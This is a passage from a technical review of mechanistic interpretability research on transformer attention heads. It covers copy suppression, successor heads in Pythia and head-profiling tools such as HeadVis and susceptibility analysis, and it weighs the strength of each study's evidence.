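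This makes 76.9% harder to interpret, because if a head with a different function can score 50%, L10H7 is only about halfway from there to 100%. McDougall and colleagues describe 76.9% as a minimum for the head's copy suppression, which seems too strong for a test with such a high baseline. The ranking is better evidence than the percentage, since L10H7 comes first among 36 heads on a test designed around its proposed mechanism.

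A second test, much stricter about attention, discards the head's actual attention scores and recalculates the score for each earlier token using only the part of the running sum that points in that token's unembedding direction. It leaves the head's output otherwise unchanged. This recovered only 25% of the KL divergence, compared with 95.2% for step 2 alone.

Both versions restrict the head's attention, but step 2 keeps the head's real attention weights on the tokens that pass the filter, while the stricter test has to reproduce those weights from the proposed mechanism. Comparing them shows that the mechanism identifies quite well which tokens L10H7 will act on but doesn't predict how strongly it will attend to them. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain exactly when, or how strongly, copy suppression happens.

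The stricter test most often failed on names and similar words. The intact head attended most to a capitalised word nine times as often as the simplified version did. In response, the researchers let each earlier token match predictions of its related forms as well as of itself, and they fitted a multiplier and a constant for every token in the vocabulary. These changes raised the recovered share to 61% on text they had not used for fitting.

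The adjustment adds about 100,000 fitted numbers, which can capture patterns such as "attend more to names" without explaining them. The 61% therefore measures copy suppression combined with a learned table of which words the head attends to most. McDougall and colleagues concluded from this result that L10H7 clearly has other important functions, but they also argued that the worst remaining failures were probably copy suppression that the test had missed. Their count of capitalised words in those failures gives some support to the idea that the test missed copy suppression, but without a suitable base rate it can't rule out other functions.

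### Why a model would learn to suppress copying

The simplest explanation is that copying is usually a good guess, but earlier layers copy too much. One "Adobe" in an article makes another more likely, and a later head can correct the earlier layers when the context favors a different word.

Another possibility is that the head prevents overconfidence in general. McDougall and colleagues measured how each head changed the spread of the model's predictions. Most heads concentrated probability on fewer tokens, but L10H7 spread it out more than any other head. It also reduced the gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy. They also write that removing L10H7 turns an overconfident model into an underconfident one. This is probably a slip, because removing a head that reduces overconfidence should do the opposite.

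A third explanation is that GPT-2 uses the same matrix for embeddings and unembeddings, which by itself pushes the model to repeat the current token. This can't be the full explanation, because models with separate matrices also have copy-suppressing heads.

McDougall and colleagues proposed checking training snapshots to see whether suppression appears along with copying. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) did this for models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, using prompts in which one name appears twice and the other name is the correct completion. At first the models copied the repeated name, which hurt their predictions, and they learned to suppress it later. In each finished model, mean ablation identified the head that suppressed the repeated name most. These heads put between 34% and 93% of their attention on the name's second occurrence.

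This order supports the idea that suppression corrects earlier copying, although the prompts come from one task and don't show what the heads do on ordinary text. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes an example that fits this idea less well. In a small model trained to sort lists, two heads at first shared the copying, then one switched to suppressing it as its range of numbers shrank, while the other kept copying. The heads worked in parallel, so the suppressing head did not receive the copying head's output and could not have been responding to a copy already in the running sum.

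### Copy suppression in other models

Evidence from larger models is weaker. In the 2023 preprint, McDougall and colleagues ran the attention test on every head in GPT-2 Medium. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three that most strongly suppressed the correct name on the indirect object task. The published version also reports copy-suppressing heads in Pythia models, up to Pythia-6B.

McDougall and colleagues measured how much each head in the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 models lowered the logit of the most strongly predicted token at places in OpenWebText where that token had already appeared in the passage. Some heads did lower it, and L26H28 in the 7-billion model and L30H24 in the 13-billion model were among the clearest examples, but their effects were much weaker than those in smaller models. The researchers suggest that models with more heads spread the behaviour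 across several of them. They did not repeat the preserving ablation in the Llama-2 models, so the share of each head's effect that copy suppression explains is unknown.

Methods that don't start from individual heads have found the same behaviour. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced the attention layers of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 much simpler heads per layer, with only 64 active at each token. One of these, in layer 8, attends to the previous subject of the text and suppresses a repeat of it. About a quarter of all the simpler heads matched behaviour spread over several of the original heads, which makes the explanation for Llama-2 more plausible. In GPT-2 Small, *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports sparse autoencoder features that make the model less likely to predict an earlier token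 again.

Other researchers have used L10H7 to form new hypotheses. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) considers heads that help a model answer correctly when the prompt contains a false statement. These heads might recall the fact, or they might only suppress copying from the prompt. If they only suppress copying, they should also make the model less likely to repeat a true statement, so a prompt containing the right answer can distinguish the two explanations.

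None of these later studies repeats the labelling or the preserving ablation on L10H7. They make it more likely that copy suppression is common in language models, but the 76.9% figure still depends on one study of one head.

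## A head with several roles in Pythia-1.4B

L12H0, a head in the middle of Pythia-1.4B, has at least two roles that seem largely unrelated, whereas L10H7, as far as anyone can tell, has mostly one. Gould and colleagues chose L12H0 in 2023 because it turns "Monday" into "Tuesday", then looked at where it matters in ordinary text. Advancing to the next item in a sequence is less than half of what the head does there.

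### Finding the head from its weights

When a successor head attends to an item in an ordered list, it promotes the next item, such as "3" for "2" or "Tuesday" for "Monday". Gould and colleagues found successor heads in models with between 31 million and 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models. They identified the heads from their weights, much as McDougall and colleagues tested what L10H7 writes. Ameisen and Batson (2024) closely followed this method on an 18-layer model in an informal research note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates*. For each token in a set of numbers, letters, days and months, they checked whether the head would add a higher logit to the successor than to any other token from the ordered lists. The best head passed for about 80% of the tokens and the next best for about 60%.

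As with L10H7, the weights show what the head can do, but not how much of its effect on ordinary text comes from doing it. This test also leaves out the tens of thousands of tokens that don't belong to any ordered list, so a head could pass easily and still mostly do something else.

### Two rules for choosing the tokens

To see what L12H0 does in practice, Gould and colleagues took 128 random 512-token passages from the Pile and applied direct-effect mean ablation at every prefix. A prefix is a passage cut off after some token, so the sample contains about 65,000 predictions. They selected predictions by two rules.

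A winning case is a prediction where ablating L12H0 lowers the correct token's logit more than ablating any other head does. Pythia-1.4B has 384 heads, so an average head would win about 170 of the 65,000 predictions.

A loss-reducing case is a prediction where ablating L12H0 raises the loss. The other heads' contributions don't matter for this rule.

The rules differ in two ways, since one compares heads and uses logits, while the other considers a single head and uses loss. Two invented predictions show how much this can matter, assuming that ablation changes only the correct token's logit:

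| | A repeated name | The next weekday |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the correct logit without L12H0 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Largest fall without any other head | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Probability of the correct token, L12H0 intact | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Probability of the correct token, L12H0 ablated | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Rise in loss (nats) | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Winning case | No | Yes |

The repeated name never appears among the winning cases because another head contributes more to predicting it. Still, this head's summed reduction in loss is over five times as large for the name as for the weekday, because the model gave the name a much lower probability.

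### Four behaviours that a program can check

Gould and colleagues sorted the selected predictions into four behaviours, using the tokens that the head attends to and the token that actually comes next:

| Behaviour | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | One of the five most attended tokens is in an ordered list, and the next token is its successor | Attends to "Monday", next token is "Tuesday" |
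| Acronym | The next token is an acronym whose last letter is the first letter of the most attended token | Attends most to "Defense", next token is "OSD" |
| Copying | The next token has already appeared in the text and is one of the five most attended tokens | Attends to "river", next token is "river" |
| Greater-than | The case isn't succession, but the next token comes later in an ordered list than one of the five most attended tokens | Attends to "first", next token is "third" |

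Everything that meets none of these conditions goes under "other". The two selection rules gave these shares:

| Behaviour | Share of winning cases | Share of reduced loss |
|---|---|---|
| Succession | 43.4% | 38.2% |
| Acronym | 23.8% | 10.8% |
| Greater-than | 18.9% | 10.5% |
| Copying | Negligible | 11.7% |
| Other | 14% | 28.7% |

Succession leads the other three behaviours by a similar margin under both rules. It makes up 50% of the winning cases and 54% of the reduced loss when we leave out the unclassified part.

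The winning cases show L12H0 working on ordered lists and acronyms, but its copying appears only in the rest of the profile. Measured by reduced loss, copying is slightly more important than acronyms. It is probably missing from the winning cases because many other heads also copy, and some of them, such as induction heads, do it more strongly. L12H0 can therefore help with many copied tokens without being the most important head at any of them. Few heads seem to complete acronyms, so L12H0 can more easily be the most important head there.

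Both profiles are correct. Winning cases show what a head does better than the rest of the model, which is useful for telling heads apart. Reduced loss shows what the head contributes, including work it shares with others, so it is the one to use for finding out what would get worse without the head.

The larger "other" share under reduced loss probably has a similar cause, since a head makes many small contributions to predictions that other heads affect more. Some of it may also be noise. If a head raised half the losses in the sample by 0.002 nats and lowered the other half by the same amount, its net effect would be zero. But the predictions it helped by chance would still add 65 nats to the reduced loss, as much as 65 successions that add one nat each.

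### How many functions are these?

Succession and greater-than are probably one function. For "1", Ameisen and Batson's best successor head promoted "2" most, then "3" and "4", along with "two", "second" and "February" from other lists. It almost always suppressed earlier items in the same list. A head with such weights would promote "third" after attending to "first" without any separate mechanism for comparing sizes. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024) provides further evidence, reporting that successor heads in Pythia models also take part in a greater-than task, in which the model has to complete a range of years with a later year.

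The greater-than label is weak evidence by itself. Suppose the head attends to five numbers in a table of unrelated numbers, and a sixth comes next. The sixth is larger than at least one of the five unless it is the smallest of all six, so it meets the condition five times out of six (apart from the few cases that count as succession). A head that simply promotes numbers wherever they are likely would therefore have many cases labeled greater-than. To rule this out, one could check whether L12H0 helps less when the next number is smaller than all the numbers it attends to.

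If we do combine the two, ordered lists account for 62.3% of the winning cases and 48.7% of the reduced loss.

The acronym cases are harder to fit into the same function. Going from "Defense" to "OSD" depends on the spelling of a word, while going from "Monday" to "Tuesday" depends on its place in a list. The alphabet is also an ordered list, so the head might handle both through some representation of letters, but no published evidence shows this. He et al. split attention layers into thousands of simpler heads and found one in layer 5 of Pythia-160M that completes abbreviations and another in layer 6 that increments numbers. So a model can implement the two behaviours separately, which is some reason to think that L12H0 combines two mechanisms.

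Copying may or may not be a separate role from succession. Ameisen and Batson represented every head in their model by how it maps ordinal tokens to one another, then used independent component analysis to look for a few patterns that the heads mix in different amounts. One pattern was succession and another was copying, each with some spread to related lists. That suggests heads can vary in how much they copy, independently of succession. But the definitions overlap in text that repeats a list. If an article mentions "Monday" and "Tuesday" and later reaches "Monday" again, a following "Tuesday" is both a successor and a copy. The published shares add up to 100%, so each case counts only once, and the split between the two behaviours depends partly on how the program assigns such cases.

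Researchers often cite L12H0 as an example of a polysemantic head. He et al. attribute its four behaviours to successor heads in general, but a study of one head cannot support that generalization. Mixed functions do seem to be common, however. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, scored heads on 20 relations between tokens, such as country to capital, by checking whether the head's weights map the first token to the second. They sorted the relations into algorithmic, knowledge, linguistic and translation categories. Among heads that implemented at least one relation, the share with relations from more than one category was 38% in GPT-2 XL, 20% in the two larger Pythia models they tested, and 11% in Llama-3.1 70B.

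These percentages probably understate how often heads mix functions. Copying a token and giving a word's first letter both count as algorithmic, so a head that did only those two things would not count as mixed. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) uses a looser criterion and a different method, and estimates that about 90% of heads in GPT-2 Small perform at least two tasks.

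### What the unclassified share leaves open

The unclassified part of L12H0's profile accounts for 28.7% of the reduced loss, more than twice the share of any identified behaviour except succession. It could consist of many small effects, or it could include a fifth behaviour that is more important than copying.

Some of the unclassified reduced loss may belong to ordered lists. If the head attends to "1" and the next token is "second", the head may well have helped by the same mechanism, even though "second" isn't the successor of "1" in the same list. Elhelo and Geva also found heads that map a unit of time to a longer one, such as "day" to "month" and "month" to "year". A head that does this could look like a successor head, and none of the four conditions would detect it. If all of the unclassified reduced loss came from cases like these, ordered lists would account for 77% instead of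 49%. Reading a sample of the unclassified cases, weighted by their effect, would narrow this range considerably.

The sample is also small. The percentages for winning cases fit a total of 143, made up of 62 successions, 34 acronyms, 27 greater-than cases and 20 others. Larger totals would fit too, but heads average 170 wins each, so the real number is probably close to 143. With 143 independent cases, the standard error of the succession share would be about 4 percentage points, and acronyms could easily lead greater-than cases by chance.

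The cases aren't independent, either, because they come from only 128 passages. One numbered contract or one page full of agency names could supply much of a category. A sample this small will also miss a function that comes up in one passage out of 200 about half the time. L12H0 might also have a different profile on ordinary web pages, which probably use numbered lists and abbreviations less than the Pile's papers and court opinions do.

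### Whether the profile depends on how the head is removed

Gould and colleagues measured only direct effects on the logits. This leaves out little for L10H7, but L12H0 has 11 layers after it, and any of them could use its output. For example, L12H0 might pass the current position in a list to a later head, which the shares above would not include. Measuring total effects could therefore change the shares of the four behaviours or add new ones.

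Ameisen and Batson tested whether successor heads that look important from their weights also look important by other measures. They ran their model on sequences such as "1 2 3 4 5" and mean-ablated each head's output. The three heads with the highest weight-based scores ranked first, third and fifth by how much ablating them lowered the correct logit. The heads in second and fourth place were in much earlier layers and had low succession scores, so they probably supply information that the later heads or MLPs need. Attribution patching, a faster approximation, agreed with the other methods on the top head but on little else. The choice of method therefore matters more for ranking the supporting heads than for finding the main successor head.

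Their sequences contain only counting, which makes the heads easy to detect. Ameisen and Batson wonder whether the same heads increment numbered lists and years, or work in prose such as "The next day, Tuesday".

Removing a whole group of heads shows more clearly whether a model needs them. Elhelo and Geva asked Pythia 12B to name the year after a given year, which it did correctly 92% of the time. When they zeroed the heads whose weights mapped years to the following year, accuracy dropped to 0%. Zeroing the same number of random heads left it at 87%, and removing the year heads lowered accuracy on unrelated tasks only from 83% to 79%. The model depends on these heads as a group for this task, but the group could include up to 150 heads, so the result doesn't show that any one of them is necessary.

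Choosing heads by where they attend works much less well. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested three models with about a billion active parameters on 118 five-item sequences of days, months, ordinals and numbers. Xu looked for successor heads by how strongly they attend to the latest item in the sequence, then ablated the top five. As a control, Xu also ablated random sets of five other heads from the same layers:

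| Model | Accuracy, intact | Fall after removing the top five | Average fall after removing random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | 38 points | 21 points |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | 81 points | 58 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76.3% | 2 points | 21 points |

Removing the chosen heads did less damage than removing random ones in OLMoE. In OLMo, the chosen heads were all in the first layer, where removing almost any five heads ruins the model. These results show a problem with the attention test rather than with successor heads, because the test doesn't check what a head writes. The top candidate in Pythia 1B gave only 7% of its attention to the latest item and 91% to the one before it.

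Xu's numbers may be unreliable, because the study also reports that GPT-2 Small prefers the right name on only 57% of indirect object prompts, while Wang and colleagues measured 99.3% on very similar ones. In OLMoE, removing the previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, cut accuracy on the sequences by 58 points. If that result holds up, it shows that a model can depend on heads that no successor profile would include. These heads may only carry information about position, with the increment itself happening elsewhere.

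## Head dashboards and rankings that do not use ablation

Xu's test chose heads by where they attend, and in OLMoE the chosen heads mattered less than random ones. Yet tools for browsing attention heads also often choose what to show by attention weight, because one run of the model gives every attention weight, and each links two tokens that a reader can look at. Other rankings use sparse autoencoder features, or how the loss responds to small changes in a head's weights. All of these methods can suggest what a head does, but their top examples can be very different from the contexts where removing the head matters most.

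### What a dashboard shows for one prediction

A head dashboard is an interactive page that shows what a head does on pieces of text, usually with several measurements side by side. McDougall and colleagues published one as a web app for exploring copy suppression. The three measurements they used to identify copy suppression don't depend on it, so a general tool can show them for any head.

Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LM Transparency Tool*, present a tool that does this for GPT-2, OPT and Llama-2 models. The user picks a sentence and a position in it. The tool then draws a graph of the connections inside the model that contributed most to the prediction there, and the other panels open from this graph:

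- Clicking on a connection between two positions brings up the head most responsible for it, along with importance scores for the other heads.
- Selecting a head opens an attention map, which shows its weight on each earlier token, and a contribution map, which shows how much the head's output from each of those tokens influenced the attention layer.
- A further panel lists the tokens whose logits the head raises or lowers most.
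- Clicking on a point in the residual stream applies the logit lens there.

The two maps can look very different. A head's attention weights at a position always add up to 1, even if the head is doing nothing useful. Its contributions add up to the head's importance at that position, so the contribution map of an idle head is almost blank.

The importance scores come from an attribution method that needs no ablation. Tufanov and colleagues say it is about 100 times faster than the usual methods, which rerun the model for every component they test. They tried the tool on models with up to 30 billion parameters.

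The tool starts from a prediction and finds the heads behind it, which is useful for asking why a model gave a strange answer. Characterizing a head requires starting from the head and finding the text where it acts. A user who only looks at sentences they thought of themselves may miss some of that text, as may an experimenter with 15 templates.

### HeadVis, panel by panel

Anthropic's HeadVis starts from the head and shows examples from a large text dataset. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, built it because a head's behaviour on general text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests. Their case studies come from Claude Haiku 3.5, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. The main views don't all select by the same quantity:

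| View | What it shows | How it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Head selector | One point for each head in the model | By per-head metrics, such as the induction score |
| Dataset examples | Where each token in a passage attends | By the largest attention weight |
| Top tokens | The tokens that attend most and those that receive most attention | By average attention |
| Principal components | Scatter plots of the head's query, key and output vectors | By the size of the vector the head writes |
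| Feature attributions | The features behind one attention weight or one output | The user picks a pair of tokens |

The head selector is a scatter plot, and the user chooses what its axes measure. One option is the induction score, which is the average attention a head gives to the token that literal copying would predict next. Olsson and colleagues measured a score like this on repeated random tokens, whereas HeadVis uses ordinary text. Heads with extreme scores are a good place to start, but the score counts only exact repeats, so it misses heads that match a word to its translation or its opposite.

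The view of dataset examples groups passages by their largest attention weight, so a reader can see weak examples as well as strong ones. It colours each token by the largest weight it gives to any earlier token, and pointing at a token shows where that attention goes. The lists of top tokens give a quick idea of a head's subject matter but don't show which tokens attend to which.

The principal component view helps users judge whether a head has one behaviour or several. HeadVis takes the pairs of tokens for which the head writes the largest vectors, collects the query, key and output vectors for those pairs, and plots each set along the few directions in which it varies most. Separate clusters suggest separate behaviours. One early head, which measures the width of a line of text, produced three clusters, while a later head that helps with multiple-choice questions produced a single cloud.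 Luger and colleagues use these plots only to form hypotheses, because the directions in which the vectors vary most may have little effect on attention.

Feature attributions explain a single attention weight. HeadVis describes the vector at each position as a sum of features from a dictionary of 10 million. If feature m has strength aₘ at the attending token and feature n has strength bₙ at the attended token, then, apart from scaling and the part of the vectors that the dictionary misses,

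attention score = Σₘ Σₙ aₘ · bₙ · (fₘ · W_QK · fₙ)

where fₘ and fₙ are the directions of the two features. Each term is the contribution of one pair of features. With strengths of 2 and 3 and an interaction of 0.5 in the brackets, a pair adds 3 to the score. A similar sum over W_OV explains what the head writes.

Luger and colleagues demonstrate this on a head that works on rhymes. In one poem, the second token of "gleam" attends to the line break after "dream". The poem has no earlier "gleam" for an ordinary induction head to match. The largest term in the attention score pairs a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line with a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. On the output side, the head copies the line break. So it works like an ordinary induction head, except that it matches sounds instead of tokens.

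Anyone can browse all the heads of Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and a subset of the heads of Haiku 3.5. Anthropic also released the code for the display, with a specification for connecting it to other models. Unlike the internal version, the release doesn't let users type in a new sentence to see a head's attention on it, or rank all heads by their attention between two chosen tokens. Luger and colleagues used both functions to study the head described next, so outsiders can't repeat those tests on Haiku.

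### A head that attends to the odd one out

This head is in a middle layer of Haiku 3.5. Its top tokens are mostly places, with some people and sports teams, but its dataset examples are hard to understand. In one passage, "Knicks" attends to "Kidd", the basketball player Jason Kidd, but "Nets" does not, although Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In another, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attends to the "a" in "we've had a real laugh".

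The Kidd example led Luger and colleagues to suspect that the head attends to things that don't belong together, so they wrote sentences to test this. The head attended from "Madrid" to Messi rather than to Modrić, although Modrić played for Real Madrid and Messi did not. It attended from "Europe" to Zambia, the only listed country outside Europe.

They then generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one of the cities is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head that ranked the cities at random would do this 20% of the time.

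Luger and colleagues used the head's weights to explain how this works. They computed a query vector for each country from the phrase "The country X" and a key vector for each city from "The city X is well known", then subtracted the average query from each query and the average key from each key. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities point in somewhat similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of +0.17. After the head's projections, the similarity between a country's query and its own cities' keys was −0.47, compared with +0.01 for cities elsewhere.

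The head therefore suppresses attention to a country's own cities rather than seeking out foreign ones, and the foreign city gets the attention that remains. Suppose each of the four domestic cities has an attention score of −2, the foreign one has a score of 0, and all other tokens in the sentence get negligible attention. Softmax then gives the foreign city 65% of the attention and each domestic one 9%. Luger and colleagues call this same-set suppression. Unlike copy suppression, it lowers attention rather than logits.

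Knowing the pattern did not make the dataset examples much easier to interpret. Some aren't about places, others show attention between places in the same region with no odd one out, and many are hard to judge either way. Luger and colleagues think they have found only part of what the head does with places, and do not have a full account even of that.

The "Ivory" example turned out to fit, but a reader could not have seen how from the tokens alone. The passage is about a trip to Zambia, and Ivory Coast is the only other country it mentions. Feature attributions showed that the largest term in the attention score paired an Ivory Coast feature at "Ivory" with a Zambian feature at "a". To find out how the Zambian feature got there, Luger and colleagues searched for other heads that attend from "a" to "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian nonprofit earlier in the passage. They found one in an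 earlier layer that writes the Zambian features the later head responds to.

When they also replaced Ivory Coast with Zambia, attention to "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08. With Lusaka, the Zambian capital, it was 0.10, and the median for 51 other African countries was 0.27. The low values for Zambia and Lusaka support the hypothesis. But 0.27 is also far below 0.87, so being a different country can't be the only reason Ivory Coast attends so strongly.

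The 98% measures how reliably the head behaves on one kind of sentence, so it is compatible with the confusing examples. It doesn't measure how much of the head's activity on ordinary text follows the same rule. McDougall and colleagues could measure this for L10H7 because they labelled a sample of web text. Luger and colleagues give no such count for this head, perhaps because many of its examples were too unclear to label. Their case study covers where the head attends but not what it writes, so we don't know which predictions it helps.

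### High attention with a small effect

Ranking examples by attention can give nearly the opposite order to ranking them by ablation effect. In the four invented cases below, removing the head takes away its contribution to the correct token's logit and changes nothing else:

| What the head does | Largest attention weight | Contribution to the correct logit | Probability of the correct token | Rise in loss without the head |
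|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attends to the first token and writes almost nothing | 0.95 | +0.02 | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Copies a name when the model is already confident | 0.90 | +2.7 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| Copies a name when the model is unsure | 0.40 | +1.2 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| Combines evidence from ten words | 0.08 | +1.6 | 0.20 | 1.43 |

The first case ranks highest by attention because the head puts its weight on the first token, as an induction head does when it has nothing to copy. In the second case, the head writes a large vector, but the model would probably get the name right without it. The last case ranks lowest by attention because the head spreads its weight over ten words, none of which gets more than 0.08. Together, those words matter more than the single name in the case above.

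Attention weights are also never negative, so a head that suppresses copying and one that promotes it could attend to the same word with the same weight.

The principal component view selects tokens by the size of the vector the head writes. This removes cases like the first one but keeps cases like the second, because a large vector doesn't imply a large change in the loss. To profile what a head contributes, it makes sense to choose tokens by ablation effect and then use attention to see which earlier words the head was using.

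### Ranking a head's features

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a survey of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small that ranks features instead of tokens. The researchers trained one autoencoder for each of the 12 attention layers, using the outputs of all 12 heads placed side by side. Each feature i is a direction dᵢ in this combined space and consists of 12 slices, one per head. The length of a slice indicates how strongly that head writes the feature, so the share of feature i that belongs to head k is

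share(i, k) = |dᵢₖ| / Σⱼ |dᵢⱼ|

In a layer with three heads, a feature with slices of length 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3 would belong 60% to the first head and 20% to each of the others.

For each head, one researcher examined the ten features with the highest shares. A dashboard for each feature showed the 20 passages where it was most active, a sample from its weaker activations, the tokens it promotes, and the earlier positions the information came from.

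This ranking favours features that one head writes almost alone, so it is closer to Gould and colleagues' winning cases than to their reduced loss. It depends only on the autoencoder's weights, so a feature that appears once in a thousand documents can rank above one that appears on every page, and a high rank doesn't show that the feature matters for the prediction. The survey also covers only ten features per head, out of about 2,000 per head in most of the autoencoders, which have 24,576 features each.

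In 14 of the 144 heads, all ten features were closely related, so each of these heads may have a single role. They include a previous-token head (L4H11), an induction head (L6H9) and a head that copies prepositions from earlier in the text (L8H1). The other 130 heads (90.3%) had features that seemed unrelated, which is the basis for the estimate that about 90% of heads do at least two different tasks.

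Two unrelated features near the top suggest that a head has at least two roles, but ten related features are only weak evidence of a single role, because sorting may have put the features of the head's most distinctive role above those of its others. Some of the 14 candidates may therefore have several roles too, which would make the true figure higher than 90%.

Errors in the opposite direction are also possible. A person may see ten unrelated features where the head follows one abstract rule, and the autoencoder may have learned features that don't correspond to anything the head does. The researchers acknowledge both problems. The "about 90%" in their main text is safer than the "at least 90%" in their abstract. The survey also leaves out anything that several heads do together, because it looks for features that depend mostly on one head.

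To check that the features reflected real roles, the researchers tested L10H2, whose top features suggested two different behaviours. One was copying a digit from earlier in the text, as when "Image 2/8" makes "8" likely after "Image 5/". The other was predicting the random characters at the end of shortened web addresses. The researchers wrote a set of prompts for each behaviour and ablated each head in the layer in turn. Ablating L10H2 did the most damage on both sets. This confirms two roles for one head out of 130, but it doesn't measure how much of the head's effect on web text comes from either role.

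The survey also helped explain why GPT-2 Small has two induction heads in the same layer. The top features of L5H1 were mostly active where at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, while those of L5H5 needed only one. The researchers tested this without the autoencoder by measuring how much attention each head gave to the token that induction would predict. On random text, L5H1's average attention rose from below 0.3 with one matching token to above 0.7 with longer matches, while L5H5's was already 0.7 with one. On real text with longer matches, they replaced one token so that only the last token still matched. L5H1's attention fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while L5H5's remained at 0.43.

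An ablation ranking on web text could easily miss this difference, because both heads would help at many of the same repeated phrases. However, the survey's list of notable heads omits L10H7, even though its function, copy suppression, is one of the best documented in the model. The list is only a selection, but a head can evidently have an important function without standing out to a reader who looks at its top ten features.

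### Susceptibility: changing a head's weights slightly

Ablation removes a head's whole output. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, instead make small changes to the head's weights and measure how the losses respond. For one head and one token, the method works roughly as follows:

1. Change the head's weights slightly at random, many times over, and keep the rest of the model fixed. The sampling procedure favours versions that stay near the original weights and keep the model's overall loss low.
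2. For each version, record the overall loss L on a sample of text and the loss ℓ at the token of interest.
3. Compute the per-token susceptibility, χ = −Cov(L, ℓ − L), across the versions.

The covariance is positive if two quantities tend to rise together and negative if one tends to fall as the other rises. An invented example with four versions of a head shows what the sign of χ means:

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Susceptibility |
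|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in overall loss | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | |
| Rise in loss at token A | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.00113 |
| Rise in loss at token B | −0.05 | −0.10 | −0.15 | −0.20 | +0.00075 |

The versions that make the model worse overall also make it worse at predicting token A, so the head probably helps the model predict A. The same versions make the model better at predicting token B, so the head probably makes it worse at predicting B. Baker and colleagues call the first pattern expression and the second suppression. They interpret the sign of each susceptibility after subtracting the head's average. Their estimate takes the average of ℓ − L from separate runs in which every weight in the model varies, so it isn't quite an ordinary covariance.

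They applied the method to a transformer with 3 million parameters, two layers of eight heads, and no MLPs. They arranged the susceptibilities in a table with a row for each token and a column for each head, then ran principal component analysis on it. One component, nearly uniform across heads, accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It separates the ends of words from their beginnings. So a token's raw susceptibility depends mostly on the kind of token, and sorting tokens by raw susceptibility would give similar lists for every head in a layer.

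The differences between heads appear only in the remaining few percent. The second pattern separates the induction heads, and the earlier heads that supply them with information, from the rest. It accounts for 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, but it appeared in all four versions of the model the researchers trained from different random starts. The third pattern gives weight to five heads, three of which earlier ablation work had linked to closing brackets. Susceptibility therefore groups heads much as ablation does.

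The two methods hardly agree on individual tokens. Baker and colleagues compared susceptibility with the change in loss under zero ablation for two heads, one from each layer, on computer code and mathematics problems, and they describe the correlation as very small. In a legal text, repeated phrases stood out clearly in the susceptibilities of another head, L1H4, but not in its ablation effects.

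Baker and colleagues take the low correlation as a sign that susceptibility adds information that ablation doesn't provide. That may be right, but the correlation would also be low if one of the measures were a poor guide to what the head does. The shared pattern could account for much of the disagreement, because it makes up nearly all of the variation in susceptibility and has little to do with any single head. Spoofing from zero ablation may also contribute. A fairer comparison would remove the shared pattern first, use mean ablation, and include all 16 heads.

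The method is expensive but feasible for larger models. Computing susceptibilities for all the heads cost Baker and colleagues about $2,000 for Pythia-410M and about $5,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

### Grouping tokens by how all the heads respond

Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, use susceptibilities to sort tokens instead of heads. They sampled 60,000 tokens from each of 13 parts of the Pile, 780,000 in total, and computed one susceptibility per head in Pythia-14M for each token. Tokens with similar lists of susceptibilities presumably follow their contexts for similar reasons. After removing the pattern common to all heads, they linked each token to its nearest neighbours and searched for groups of tokens with many links to each other and few to tokens outside the group.

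They found 510 such clusters. Some separate different uses of the same token. For example, asterisks that mean multiplication and asterisks that mark italics are in different clusters, as are slashes in dates and slashes in web addresses. Other clusters group different tokens, such as "will", "must", "should" and "would" after a subject. In a random sample of 30 clusters, most had a single theme that described more than 90% of their tokens.

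Gordon and colleagues then compared the clusters with features from sparse autoencoders. A cluster counted as a match if some feature was unusually active on its tokens and mostly inactive on those of other clusters. Of the 510 clusters, 259 (50.8%) had a match. The features came from a different model, Pythia-70M, which may have lowered the number. Gordon and colleagues also warn against overinterpreting this figure, because each token belongs to only one cluster but usually activates several features.

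The clusters persisted to some extent in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, where tokens from the same cluster were still closer together than random groups of tokens. But searching the larger models directly gave only 241 to 358 clusters, fewer than in the smallest model. Gordon and colleagues suggest that sampling is harder and distances are noisier in larger models.

These clusters come from all the heads together, so they don't describe any single head. We could still use them to profile a head by averaging its ablation effects within each of the 510 clusters.

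### What disagreement between rankings can reveal

Agreement between two rankings is stronger evidence when they rely on different measurements. In HeadVis, the dataset examples and the lists of top tokens both come from attention weights, so it is unsurprising when they suggest the same subject. The evidence for the two roles of L10H2 is more convincing because some of it came from the weights of an autoencoder and the rest from changes in loss.

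If attention is high at a token but the ablation effect is small, the next step is to check the size and direction of the head's output. A near-zero output means the head was idle, while a large one needs the same checks as a high attribution with a low total effect. If attention is low but the effect is large, the head has probably spread its attention over many tokens, and summing the contributions from related words may show what they have in common.

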